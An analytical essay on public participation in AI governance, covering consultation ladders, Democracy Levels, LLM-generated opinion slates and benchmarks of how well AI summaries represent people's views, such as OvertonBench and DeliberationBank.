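How well the ladder fits AI depends on whether people can switch assistants. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) applies the ladder to AI by drawing on Henri Lefebvre, the French philosopher who argued that residents should shape their own cities. The paper treats AI as part of a society's infrastructure, like streets and schools. This suits an assistant that a hospital makes all its patients use. It is less convincing for an app, because a dissatisfied user can switch to another chatbot, while someone whose neighbourhood the city is about to clear can't change city governments overnight. Companies can say with some justification that their customers are free to leave at any time.

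But users are less free to leave than this suggests. Ovadya and colleagues point out that AI systems don't work well with one another and that companies build them into devices and services. Personalisation also makes leaving harder. If an assistant has spent a year learning a woman's medication, her sister's name and how far she can walk in the heat, she loses all of that when she changes provider, unless she can take her stored data with her. So the more the assistant adapts to her, the less she can pressure the company by threatening to leave. The socialist's neighbours can't apply this pressure at all, because they were never customers.

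A company may already know what people want. An essay republished by The Living Library argues that politicians who ignore the public are sometimes misinformed about its wishes, but often simply have no incentive to follow them. Collecting more opinions helps with misinformation but does little about incentives. The essay still says that citizens' contributions are useful in many cases. A company that wrongly believes users like secret memory can learn from a survey, and will probably change course. If the company knows users dislike secret memory but earns money from it, a better survey won't help.

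The defenders' best reply is that without consultation, a few dozen employees would settle the default by themselves, and the woman who takes lithium would still be unable to compel or dismiss them. Reaching the fourth rung is therefore an improvement, even if companies should go further. The power to compel also need not belong to the participants. A regulator could require a company to answer them in public, and a court could enforce a promise the company had made to them. Consultation would then be one of several sources of legitimacy, providing knowledge of what people want while elected institutions provided the authority. This combination also partly accommodates Himmelreich's preference for improving existing institutions.

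### The people who were not chosen

Even if a company bound itself to follow a randomly chosen group, everyone outside the group would have to live with decisions by people they had not elected and could not remove. The philosopher Cristina Lafont developed the best-known version of this objection, against proposals to let small citizens' assemblies decide political questions. She calls these proposals shortcuts because they avoid the slow work of persuading everybody else, and argues that the rest of the public would have to defer blindly.

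The objection is especially awkward for deliberative polls. Their defenders say that participants can stand in for the public because they resemble it, and that their final answers deserve more weight because discussion has changed their views. But people whose views have changed resemble the public less than they did before. After the discussions at Meta's 2023 forum, for example, far fewer of the Spanish participants than before wanted a chatbot to say in every answer that it is a bot. A Spaniard who wants that reminder but did not attend would have to trust that the discussion would have changed his mind too. He hasn't heard the arguments, and he may know something about his elderly father's use of chatbots that nobody in the small groups mentioned.

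An ordinary survey avoids this difficulty because its participants keep thinking like the rest of the public. But it does not capture the considered opinions that deliberation produces, and it still cannot show that people who were not asked agreed to anything.

Twelve jurors chosen largely by lot can send a stranger to prison, but they use a power that an elected legislature gave them, a judge supervises them, and a convicted person can appeal. A company's panel has none of this support, so juries are a weaker counterexample than they seem. Selection by lot is also fair partly because everyone has an equal chance of a place, whereas the American sample for Meta's forum came from an online panel that people had chosen to join.

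Ovadya and colleagues respond to a related worry, that most people are too busy to help govern AI, by saying that not everyone needs to be interested all the time. That is true of participation, but Lafont objects to people being bound by a chosen group's conclusions. The more promising answer, which Lafont herself accepts, is to use the group to start a public debate rather than to settle it. A company could publish the group's reasons along with its conclusion and give the public a few months to object before setting the default.

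### Credit for decisions already made

Arnstein reproduced a poster by French students that conjugates the verb "participate" but ends with "they profit". She wrote that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides while only some sides benefit. An AI company could do this by deciding to switch memory on for everyone, consulting the public afterward, and then announcing that it had listened. The sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues call this participation-washing, and OpenAI warned its grant applicants against it.

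*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an online essay, cites OpenAI's call for grant proposals as an example of people wanting democratic tools to make AI legitimate without real accountability. It suggests that many people in AI would prefer a democracy with the politics removed. The call for proposals is weak evidence of such a motive, since OpenAI said openly that the experiments would not bind it.

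People who favour consultation provide better evidence that it can bring a company such benefits. Ovadya and colleagues include a checklist to help organisations decide how much power to hand over. They list "decreased criticism or consequences" as a possible reason to hand over more, because people regard the process as legitimate. They add that acting early can speed up favourable regulation, and that being first may attract respect and news coverage. They appeal to self-interest because they are trying to persuade companies to give power away. But a company could get some of these benefits just by appearing to consult.

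According to this argument, consultation does harm by reassuring the public, so that people push less hard for laws. Nobody cited here has measured whether this happens. It is plausible, but it is also plausible that people who have spent a weekend discussing chatbots push harder.

Defenders of consultation can point to published data. Anyone can see in the full tables from Meta's 2023 forum that support for secret memory fell, and can hold Meta's products to that result. Publishing them would be risky for a company interested only in appearances. But data on opinions can't show whether the company had already made up its mind. To show that it hadn't, the company would have to publish its plan before asking, along with the results that would lead it to change the plan. If it then switched memory on despite a clear no, everyone could see that it had overruled the public.

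Some critics conclude from examples of empty consultation that democratising AI is a mistake. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) resist this kind of inference in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They discuss eight sceptical arguments that they regard as plausible misconceptions, while accepting that democratisation may have real drawbacks. An empty consultation is a reason to distrust the company that held it, but not a reason to leave the next decision entirely to that company's staff.

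### When a language model writes the summary

Fish and colleagues, who designed the method for producing slates, recognise that language models are opaque and that relying on them can threaten the legitimacy of a democratic process. A woman whose objection is dropped from the minutes can ask the clerk why, but if a model leaves her view out of a slate, nobody can reliably explain why, and she may not be able to tell a fair summary from a biased one.

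The problem is worse for people who didn't take part. Ovadya and colleagues assess the Habermas machine, the AI system that drafts common-ground statements, and conclude that outsiders largely have to trust its researchers. Outsiders can read the final statement but can't find out why the model produced that wording. A participant might also gain extra influence by stating a very extreme opinion.

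As a remedy, Fish and colleagues propose the vote described earlier, which tests the model's slate against rival statements before the organisers adopt it. This is a persuasive answer to opacity, because the ratings justify the slate and anyone can add them up. Nobody has to understand how the model arrived at the slate, just as voters don't have to know how a candidate wrote her speech.

The abortion study by Fish and colleagues shows on a small scale what such a check looks like. A fresh sample of 100 people rated the five statements on the slate and five from a rival slate that GPT-4o wrote using a simpler method. At most six people preferred any one rival statement to the statement assigned to them, and a violation of BJR would have required 20. But the same model wrote both slates, so this was an easier test than a comparison with statements written by people.

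The vote gives participants the limited power to reject a false account of what they think, but no say in what the company does with an accurate one. A company could hold the vote, publish an accurate slate showing that most people want assistants to ask before storing medical details, and still store them without asking.

### Grading how much power has moved

"Democratic" is too vague a word to describe these differences, so several researchers have proposed scales. The Democracy Levels, by Ovadya and colleagues, describe how much of a decision has passed from a single authority, such as a company, to a democratic process. They are modelled on the levels engineers use to describe how much of the driving a car does itself. Some of the creators work at Meta or at Remesh, the platform behind Global Dialogues, and these organisations' own exercises would be graded on the scale.

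The table applies the levels to an invented rule, that an assistant must ask before it stores anything about a user's health.

| Level | What the public does | What happens to the health rule |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Staff write the rule and can drop it whenever they like. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | 500 people recommend asking first. Staff decide what that means and whether to do it. |
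| L2 | Specifies the decision | Participants write the rule. It takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under criteria fixed in advance. |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company can't veto the rule. Only a process agreed beforehand can find it infeasible. |
| L4 | Gets binding decisions automatically | A new binding process starts whenever the company wants to store another kind of personal data. |
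| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies that check one another decide when and how to hold such processes. |

At L1, the staff could honour the recommendation by adding one line to the sign-up screen, which few users read. At L2, the participants would decide whether users must be asked once or every time, but the force of that decision depends on the company's grounds for a veto. If the company may reject any rule that "harms the user experience", it can reject this one because being asked is mildly annoying, and the participants then have no more power than at L1, despite the extra procedure. The exception for infeasible rules creates the same danger at L3 if the company's own engineers decide what is feasible.

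Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at L1. With some hesitation, they also place Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* there. In that project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. Anthropic could have reached L2 by deciding beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept the principles. Meta's Oversight Board operates at L4 when it rules on individual posts, but only at L1 when it advises on policy. It was also never meant to represent the public, so a company can give up power without giving it to the people its decisions affect.

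The levels address some of the sceptics' arguments better than others. From L3 upwards, participants can compel the company, but at L3 the company still chooses the question and when to ask it. It gives up control of the timing only at L4, where the process starts automatically. The levels do not address Lafont's objection. If anything, her objection is stronger at higher levels, because a randomly chosen group that binds millions of people needs a better justification than one that only advises.

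A higher level can also produce a worse rule. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an authority to a badly made decision, and propose judging each process on qualities such as how informed its participants are and how well it resists manipulation. Suppose the participants in an L3 process had heard about companies selling medical records but not about dehydration. They might forbid assistants from storing health details, even with permission. The company would have to comply, and the woman who takes lithium would get no warning before her hiking holiday.

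A company can be at L4 on one subject and at L0 on another, and it can limit a binding decision to, say, two years. This flexibility makes the scale easier to adopt, because a company can begin with one rule and see what happens, but it also makes the scale easy to exploit. A company could let the public decide how warmly its assistant greets people, promote the arrangement as L3, and keep every decision about memory and advertising to itself. Readers can check such a claim by asking which subjects are still at L0.

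## Does feeling represented show that people are represented?

Researchers usually test whether a statement represents people by asking them. In their abortion study of August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked, "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" The answers measure perceived representativeness. They deserve some weight, because respondents know better than any researcher whether a statement says what they think. But respondents can't tell from the wording how other people understood it, or which statements the organisers never wrote.

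### More room at the top

Fish and colleagues first tried their method in 2023, in a pilot on chatbot personalisation. A hundred people who had not helped to produce the slate rated its statements on five levels, and 93 of them chose one of the top two for their assigned statement. When nearly everyone gives a high rating, the scale can't separate a good slate from a very good one. The 2024 study used seven levels, scored from 0 to 6: "very poorly", "poorly", "moderately", "well", "very well", "excellently" and "exceptionally". The midpoint was deliberately set at "well", so that people had three higher levels to distinguish a statement they broadly agree with from one that matches their view in detail.

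A drawback of the extra levels is that few people could explain the difference between "excellently" and "exceptionally". One person's 5 may be another's 6, and some of the results below depend on the step from 5 to 6. The two studies' headline figures are also not comparable, because both the scale and the subject changed. In 2024, 84 of 100 people chose one of the top two levels, but those levels were harder to reach than the top two of five.

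### Counting only the matched statement

Since a slate only has to give each person one statement that captures her view, Fish and colleagues scored only one statement per person. They assigned 20 people to each of the five statements, chose the assignment with the highest average rating, and ignored the other ratings.

This is a sensible way to score a slate, but it also raises the result. Suppose each of five statements has a 40 per cent chance of getting a top rating from any given person, independently of the others. The chance that a person gives none of them a top rating is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so about 92 per cent of people would give at least one a top rating. In a group of 100, the rule of 20 people per statement would hardly lower that figure, because about 40 people would give each statement a top rating and only 20 are needed to fill its places. An organiser could then announce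 that 92 per cent of people felt excellently represented, although each statement got a top rating from only about 40 per cent of them.

Real ratings aren't independent, which weakens the effect. If three of the five statements are nearly the same, a person who dislikes one will probably dislike all three. In the extreme case, where she rates all three the same, she has three chances instead of five, and the 92 per cent falls to 78 (1 − 0.6³). How much the effect raises a real score depends on the statements, so a matched score means little until somebody scores another slate in the same way.

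### The abortion study

For each of its two surveys, the team recruited 110 American residents through Prolific. It removed answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot or showed almost no effort, then picked 100 people who reflected the population by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. The first 100 wrote the opinions from which the process made its slate. The second 100, the validation sample, only judged the slate. This separation is important because a slate can fit the people it was made from better than it fits anyone else. However, the validation sample was young, with only seven of the 100 aged 55 or older, compared with about 40 per cent of American adults.

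Three of the five statements on the slate say that abortion should be legal and that the decision belongs to the woman. One says it should be illegal in most cases. The last says abortion should not be used as birth control but should be allowed when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. It also says there should be more education.

For comparison, GPT-4o was given everything the first hundred people had written and generated a baseline slate in response to a single request. The validation sample rated all ten statements in random order.

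| Rating of the assigned statement | Slate from the process | Baseline slate |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| Excellently (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Very well (4) | 10 | 13 |
| Well (3) | 5 | 6 |
| Moderately (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Poorly (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The mean of all ratings across the ten statements was 2.74. This includes the statements that people reject, which the 5.31 leaves out, so the difference between the two figures can't simply be credited to the process. The low mean does show that participants did not rate everything highly, which makes the 5.31 more believable.

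The fair comparison is with 5.15, a gap of 0.16 points, which is equivalent to 16 of the 100 raters each moving up one level. If two separate groups of 100 had rated the slates, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The actual comparison should be somewhat more precise because the same people rated both slates, but a new sample of 100 could still show no gap. The elaborate process, which has a proof behind it, therefore made people feel at most slightly better represented than one request to a chatbot did.

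The baseline slate also covers more of the range of opinion than the slate from the process, which the mean scores don't show. The baseline has five distinct positions: two versions of legal abortion (one of them at every stage of pregnancy), legality up to a certain point, a ban with exceptions, and a total ban. The slate from the process uses three of its five places for nearly the same view. But the scoring assigns exactly 20 people to each statement. The baseline has only two clearly pro-choice statements for about 60 people, so some of them have to accept the time limit, and some opponents of abortion who would allow exceptions probably have to accept the total ban. Part of the baseline's lower score is therefore a penalty for giving too much space to rare views. That penalty is right if the reader wants to know how common each view is, but a reader who wants to know which views exist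 would learn more from the baseline.

The repetition is deliberate. Of the first hundred people, about 60 liked one of two pro-choice example statements best, so three of the five places on the slate is a proportional share. About eight preferred an example that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it afterwards, but no statement on the slate expresses that position. Eight people are too few for balanced justified representation (BJR) to guarantee them a statement. They would also be too few to lower the average rating much. If all eight had dropped from a 6 to a 3, the mean would have fallen by 0.24 points.

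### Whether anyone would rather have another statement

A sharper test is to count how many people would leave their assigned statement for a rival. Fish and colleagues looked for the largest group of people who all rated the same statement from the other slate at or above some level and rated their assigned statements below that level. A group of 20 would violate balanced justified representation (BJR).

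For the slate from the process, the largest such group had five people, who thought the baseline's statement supporting a total ban captured their view "exceptionally" and rated their assigned statement lower. For the baseline, nine people preferred one of the pro-choice statements from the other slate. A simpler test counts everyone who rated a particular rival statement at least one level above their assigned one, which gives at most six people for the process and 12 for the baseline. Both tests favour the process more clearly than the means do. The five people's ratings also show that the process's slate lacked a statement supporting a total ban, which an average could not show.

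The test compared each slate with only five rivals, though, all from the same model, so it can detect a breach but can't rule one out. Perhaps 20 people would have preferred a statement that was in neither slate, such as one combining a time limit with free contraception.

The ratings do rule out some breaches of BJR, even by statements nobody wrote. To breach BJR at "excellently", a rival statement would need the support of 20 people who rated their assigned statement below that level. The slate from the process had only 16 such people, so no statement could have breached BJR at that level or a lower one. A breach was possible only at "exceptionally", since 46 people rated their assigned statement below that. On the baseline slate, 22 people gave ratings below "excellently", so the ratings don't rule out a breach at that level.

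That reasoning assumes the ratings reflect what people really thought. If all 100 people had answered "exceptionally" out of politeness, nobody could have preferred any rival, and the slate would have passed every test of this kind. Generous ratings raise the average and also make failure impossible to detect, which is the best argument for the awkward seven-level scale.

### Judging a whole summary

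Most companies and governments read a summary of a consultation, and a summary has no separate statements to match people with. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests summaries on a large scale with a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions on technology, social media and public policy, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, which makes 3,000 in all. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and 4,500 other people judged them, six for each summary. Every judge first wrote down a personal opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

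- representativeness, or how well it captures the judge's own opinion
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or how suitable it seems as a basis for decisions

The best-of-several effect doesn't arise here, because each person rates one text and can't fall back on a better match. Each judge also compared the summary with a second one, which removes much of the effect of generous rating, since a person who likes everything still has to say which text she likes more. But a long summary can give her view half a sentence and her opponents' view a page, and she may or may not call that representation.

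The finding that summaries cover minority views less well gets the most attention. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Opinions from those who said yes scored lower on representativeness, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and by about 0.02 for AI. The tariff gap is not trivial, since it is about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models tested (0.622 and 0.550 on the average of all four dimensions).

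But those scores came from a small language model that the researchers had trained on human ratings, not from people. The scoring model's ratings correlate only moderately with people's, at about 0.48, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in the pattern of scores and 0 no relation. When it ranked five models by representativeness, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.60, and a random ordering of five models would do at least that well more than one time in six. A scoring model of this quality might give lower scores to any unusual or hesitant opinion, regardless of what is in the summary.

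It is also unclear who counts as a minority. One person who claimed to hold a minority view had written that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which is a common opinion. The researchers also used software to pick out the most unusual texts, including one from somebody who uses AI to ferment kombucha at home. These texts scored lower as well, by 0.03 to 0.04, while randomly chosen texts showed almost no gap. Yet fewer than one in ten people counted as a minority by both definitions. Leaving kombucha out of a summary of public opinion on AI does no harm. The result for tariffs is more worrying, because a politician who reads only the majority's reasons may never learn that there are others.

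### Counting the views an answer covers

An average can hide a neglected group, so another approach is to count groups. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OvertonBench, a test of the answers AI models give to contested questions. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as reasonable in public debate. The 1,208 American participants each took three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated answers from eight models, and voted on at least ten opinions by other participants. The rating question was "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", with five levels from "not at all" to "fully".

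The votes sort people into groups who agree with one another, and each group stands for a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions:

OvertonScore = average over questions of (viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found)

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a better guide to how the test works than to how today's assistants would perform. On gun control, where participants fell into six groups, seven of the models covered no viewpoint at all. The eighth covered two, for a score of 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 on that question. About 66 per cent of participants held those two viewpoints, so the model scores about 0.66 on a second version of the measure, which weights each viewpoint by its number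 of supporters. The unweighted score counts every group equally, whatever its size, but a model can do well on the weighted score by satisfying the largest group.

The unweighted version is also fragile because some groups are very small. About 60 people answered each question, and on defunding the police they split into 17 groups. On diversity programmes, one model got credit for one of the four viewpoints, but only one participant (1.7 per cent) supported that viewpoint. Her rating counted as much as that of a group with dozens of members.

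OvertonBench also provides a real example of the best-of-several effect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated average coverage if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models covered it. The average rose from about 0.39 to 0.69, although no answer had improved. It would have risen to about 0.98 if the models' chances of covering a viewpoint were independent, so the models evidently tend to please and disappoint the same groups. Combining statements from a single model into a slate may well also add less coverage than independent chances would.

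Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer includes more perspectives. Their own measure includes two drawbacks that the OvertonScore leaves out: one group's view may make another group like the answer less, and a longer answer is harder to read. This is a fair criticism of the definition, since nothing in the formula rewards brevity. In practice, though, adding a perspective can lower the score, because coverage depends on people's ratings. If a new paragraph annoys one group enough to push its average rating below 4, the answer no longer counts as covering that group's viewpoint.

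### Feeling represented or finding one's view in the text

A socialist who asks about rent control might read an answer that gives two accurate sentences to his position and two to the landlords'. He would say that the answer includes his view, but he might give it a 2 for representing his perspective because he thinks the other half is wrong. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to include many perspectives in one answer, changed the instructions for OvertonBench's automatic judge so that it checked whether an answer included a perspective instead of predicting how represented a single user would feel. The paper acknowledges that this changes the definition of representation, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

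*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (PluralEval) measures representation without asking people whether they feel represented. It breaks down answers that people wrote in ordinary online discussions into separate claims, then checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage got worse when the user revealed a belief, because the model started to agree with the user. This is a serious problem for judging personalisation by how represented users feel. An assistant that knew the socialist's politics could leave out the landlords' arguments, and he would probably feel better represented even though the answer covered fewer claims.

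*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a test can measure coverage only of the viewpoints that its method of collecting opinions brings out. If nobody made a claim in the discussion, a check of claims can't detect that the answer omits it. The same limit applies to OvertonBench, whose groups come from Americans on Prolific.

### When a model does the rating

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers would like language models to predict them. In DeliberationBank, general-purpose models received the same question, personal opinion and summaries that a person had seen, but the correlation between their ratings and the person's was always below 0.4. For representativeness, it was between 0.30 and 0.35 for the better models. Some of this disagreement may arise because two people with the same opinion can rate the same summary differently.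 Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so the data can't show how high a correlation is possible.

The results from OvertonBench look much better, but most of the predicting model's apparent skill comes from knowing whether a person tends to give high or low ratings on a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, predicted individual ratings on the five-level scale with an average error of 0.66 and a correlation of 0.66, after seeing how the same person rated other answers to the same question. Averaging that person's ratings of the other seven answers, without reading anything, gives an error of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.64. The small difference also suggests that rating habits, or similarities between the models' answers, explain a large part of the human scores.

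Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between people's ranking of the models and a ranking made with the judge's help. To get this figure, they replaced one model's human ratings at a time with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. The December 2025 version of the paper also lists each model's predicted score on 15 political questions. Ranking the eight models by those predictions alone gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. The biggest error is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh of eight in the human ratings and first in the judge's predictions. The scores are close together, so small errors can reorder them, but a company that chose between models using the judge's predictions could easily pick one that people like less. The researchers recommend using the judge to narrow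 down candidates before a full human study.

### Four flaws and a study that would separate them

A slate or summary can get good ratings and still be flawed. Its statements may be vague, it may omit a view that people hold, it may repeat a point, or its raters may be generous. The table shows how well each measure detects these problems.

| Measure | Vague wording | Missing view | Duplicated statements | Generous raters |
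|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the assigned statement | No, vagueness can raise it | Barely, if few people hold the view | No | No |
| Ratings of all the other statements | Often, because other groups like it too | No | Yes, the same people rate the copies alike | Yes |
| Defection to a rival statement | Only if a rival is more precise | Only if a rival expresses the view | Only if the copies crowd out a large group | No, people at the top of the scale cannot defect |
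| Choice between two summaries | No | Only if one of them includes the view | Not reliably | Largely removes the problem |
| OvertonScore | No | Yes, if enough holders are in the sample | Does not apply to a single answer | No |
| Check of separate claims | Probably, because specific claims are absent | Yes, if somebody voiced the view | No | Does not use ratings |

The second row requires no extra data, because organisers who match people to statements already have their ratings of the other statements. In the abortion study, the people assigned to the anti-abortion statement were very critical of the three pro-choice ones, so those three are not vague. Every group rated the three almost identically, which shows that they are near copies. The statement about birth control may be vague, because it names some cases in which abortion should be legal but doesn't say what the law should be in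 the others. Someone who would ban abortion in those other cases and someone who would allow it could both feel that it captures their view "excellently".

No measure in the table deals well with that kind of agreement, because all of them are taken before anyone acts on the words. A study could include that step. For example, researchers could ask people about assistants that remember health details. Before seeing any statements, each participant would write down an opinion and decide practical cases, such as whether an assistant should store the name of a medicine the user mentions in passing, or bring it up three months later without being asked.

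The researchers would then show each participant one of five slates, chosen at random:

1. the slate that the process produced
2. the same slate without the statement for one sizeable group
3. the same slate with a reworded copy of one statement added
4. the same slate with every statement made vaguer
5. a slate that a model wrote without reading anybody's opinion

To keep the best-of-several effect out of the results, researchers would use each person's written opinions to assign them a statement before anyone rated anything. Everyone would also rate an empty statement, such as "assistants should behave well", and one that contradicts their own answers. People who rate both highly are generous raters, and the researchers could adjust for that. Finally, each participant would read the rule that a company had derived from their assigned statement and rate the statement again.

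Each flaw should affect the ratings differently. If a statement is vague, like "assistants should respect privacy", people will rate it highly at first, but those whose practical answers conflict with the rule will give it a lower second rating. If a view is missing, only the people who hold it will rate the second slate lower than the first. The added copy should barely change the ratings, and people will rate it like the original. The fifth slate would show how high a matched score can go when nobody has listened to the public.

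Given how much ratings varied in the abortion study, the researchers would need about 600 people per slate, or about 3,000 in total, to reliably detect a difference of 0.16 points. DeliberationBank recruited 7,500. It would be harder to get a company to write down, in advance, the rule it would derive from each statement than to recruit enough people.

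## Whose answers count, and whether AI can answer for people

A study of 3,000 people measures ratings more precisely than a study of 100, but organisers of either still have to decide which population their sample should resemble. American organisers often match theirs to the census, so that every adult resident counts equally, including people who will never use a chatbot. That suits a question about political persuasion, which also affects voters who don't use an assistant. A census-matched sample is less suitable for deciding whether an assistant should remember health information by default if the same default applies to users in Lagos and São Paulo.

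### What a matched sample matches

For their 2023 pilot on chatbot personalisation, Fish and colleagues recruited two groups of 100 American residents through Prolific and closely matched both to the population on age, sex and race. One group wrote the opinions behind a slate of five statements, and the other, the validation sample, only rated the slate. For example, people aged 68 or older made up 15 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of the other, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. But they did not match the groups on politics or on how much people used AI.

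Those traits can matter more than the ones organisers usually choose. Anthis and colleagues compared ways of involving people in AI policy, using quotas for political affiliation as well as age, gender and race. People who had used AI more, liked it more or were more conservative were more satisfied with every process. Gender and race did not significantly predict which process people preferred. In Meta's 2023 forum, too, people who had used chatbots started with different opinions from those who had not.

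Suppose 30 per cent of the population use AI every day, but 60 per cent of an online panel do. If 80 per cent of daily users and 50 per cent of everyone else want assistants to remember health details, the panel will show 68 per cent support when the true figure is 59 per cent. Asking 100,000 panel members instead of 1,000 would not reduce this error. Organisers can correct it by weighting the answers if they know how common daily use is, but weighting cannot make up for the absence of people who never join a panel.

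### How far chance could move 93 per cent

In the pilot, 93 of the 100 people in the validation sample said that their assigned statement captured their view "mostly" or "perfectly". Another 100 people would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a percentage, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.93 and n = 100, it runs from about 86 to 97 per cent. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true share.

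The calculation assumes a random draw from the population, so it accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It doesn't allow for the people who never join Prolific, or for the favourable effect of scoring only each person's best-matched statement.

The interval also describes the slate as a whole, but the evidence for each of the five statements came from only 20 people's ratings. If 19 of the 20 had rated a statement highly, the interval for that statement would run from about 76 to 99 per cent. A company could not tell from so wide an interval whether the statement suits nearly everyone it is meant for or fails about a quarter of them.

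### Questions that suggest their answers

Four of the five statements in the pilot's slate were about privacy or user control, and the fifth was about avoiding false information. None opposed personalisation outright, but each limited it. One reason may be that the survey asked for limits. It told participants to imagine "designing the rules for chatbot personalization" that every company would have to follow, and the model then had to begin each statement with "The most important rule for chatbot personalization is". Someone who wants an assistant to use everything it knows can phrase that as a rule, but asking for a restriction is easier. Of the seven people the slate represented least well, three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks to privacy.

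Scenarios can also influence which topics people raise. Before writing their opinions, participants considered three cases, one of which asked whether a chatbot should break distressing news more gently to a depressed user. Truthfulness later appeared in 48 of the 100 written opinions and in one of the five statements. Some of those 48 people might have mentioned it without the scenario, but it is unknown how many. There is better evidence that participants raised privacy and control on their own, since Fish and colleagues saw nothing in their introduction that pointed to either topic, and 72 participants mentioned at least one of them.

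After writing, participants also rated six example statements from GPT-4, one of which said that users should always be able to opt out. The model used these ratings to predict what else each person would like, so a different set of examples might have led to a different slate.

The people in the validation sample saw neither the scenarios nor the six examples, so their high ratings can't be due to either. But they had read only a short introduction, and every statement they rated came with a justification and an illustration. Someone who has never thought about chatbot memory is likely to agree when they read that user control "ensures user autonomy", but they might have agreed just as readily with a well-argued case for letting the assistant manage memory itself.

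People without a settled view still answer such questions because a survey makes answering easy and declining awkward. Paid participants want to finish, and leaving a blank feels like failing, so they put together an answer from whatever is in their minds, such as a news story, an experience with their bank or the example they have just read. Their answers are sincere but might differ a week later. Anthis and colleagues asked people to divide a budget among four priorities before and after each process. The division changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when people joined the discussion themselves, and by 13.9 when an AI agent spoke for them. Some of that change is probably due to persuasion, but without a control group nobody can separate it from the normal variation in opinions people have only just formed.

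Organisers could easily test how stable people's answers are. They could offer "I have no view on this" as an answer, ask the same people the same question a month later, and show half of the participants different scenarios. If the two halves produced different slates, the company would know that the scenarios in its introduction had affected the result.

### Answers that no participant wrote

Some survey participants paste the questions into a chatbot, so their answers do not represent any population. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for such answers in a short survey on drones and privacy, which 250 Americans took in July and August 2025. Their software recorded copying, pasting and typing. They suspected AI use if a participant copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to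 using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

The Prolific figure matters more here because Fish and colleagues, Anthis and colleagues and the Collective Intelligence Project all recruited on Prolific. Eight per cent is low, but the sample was only 50 people, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 19 per cent. The earlier studies that Xu and Malkin review found between 21 and 46 per cent, using other methods and often other platforms.

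The suspected answers were longer than the others (a median of 31 words against 12), covered more themes and resembled one another more. Only 11 per cent of them asked drone operators to delete people's data, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. If chatbots do ask for deletion that much less often than people, a sample with 8 per cent chatbot answers would show 28 per cent wanting deletion instead of 30. On Mechanical Turk the figure would fall to 14 per cent. However, 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. Many of the suspects may also have been careless, since a third of them failed a reading question that current chatbots answer correctly.

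Similar answers are a particular danger for slates of statements. Balanced justified representation protects any group that is large enough and agrees, so it would treat 20 copies of a chatbot's usual opinion the same as 20 like-minded people. With 100 participants and five statements, 20 machine-written answers would be enough to secure a statement, but eight would not.

The remedies Xu and Malkin tried have drawbacks. When they asked people on Prolific to agree not to use AI, suspected cases fell from four to none, a drop small enough to be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27 per cent of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Xu and Malkin therefore advise researchers to allow pasting but record it. That seems sensible for most subjects, but in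 a survey about privacy, the people who most dislike being watched may refuse to take part if they learn that the page logs their typing. The sample would then understate how much people value privacy.

Recording also can't distinguish an invented opinion from a real one that a participant asked a chatbot to tidy up. Throwing out both kinds of answer would exclude some people who write with difficulty or in a second language, and a broad survey should include them.

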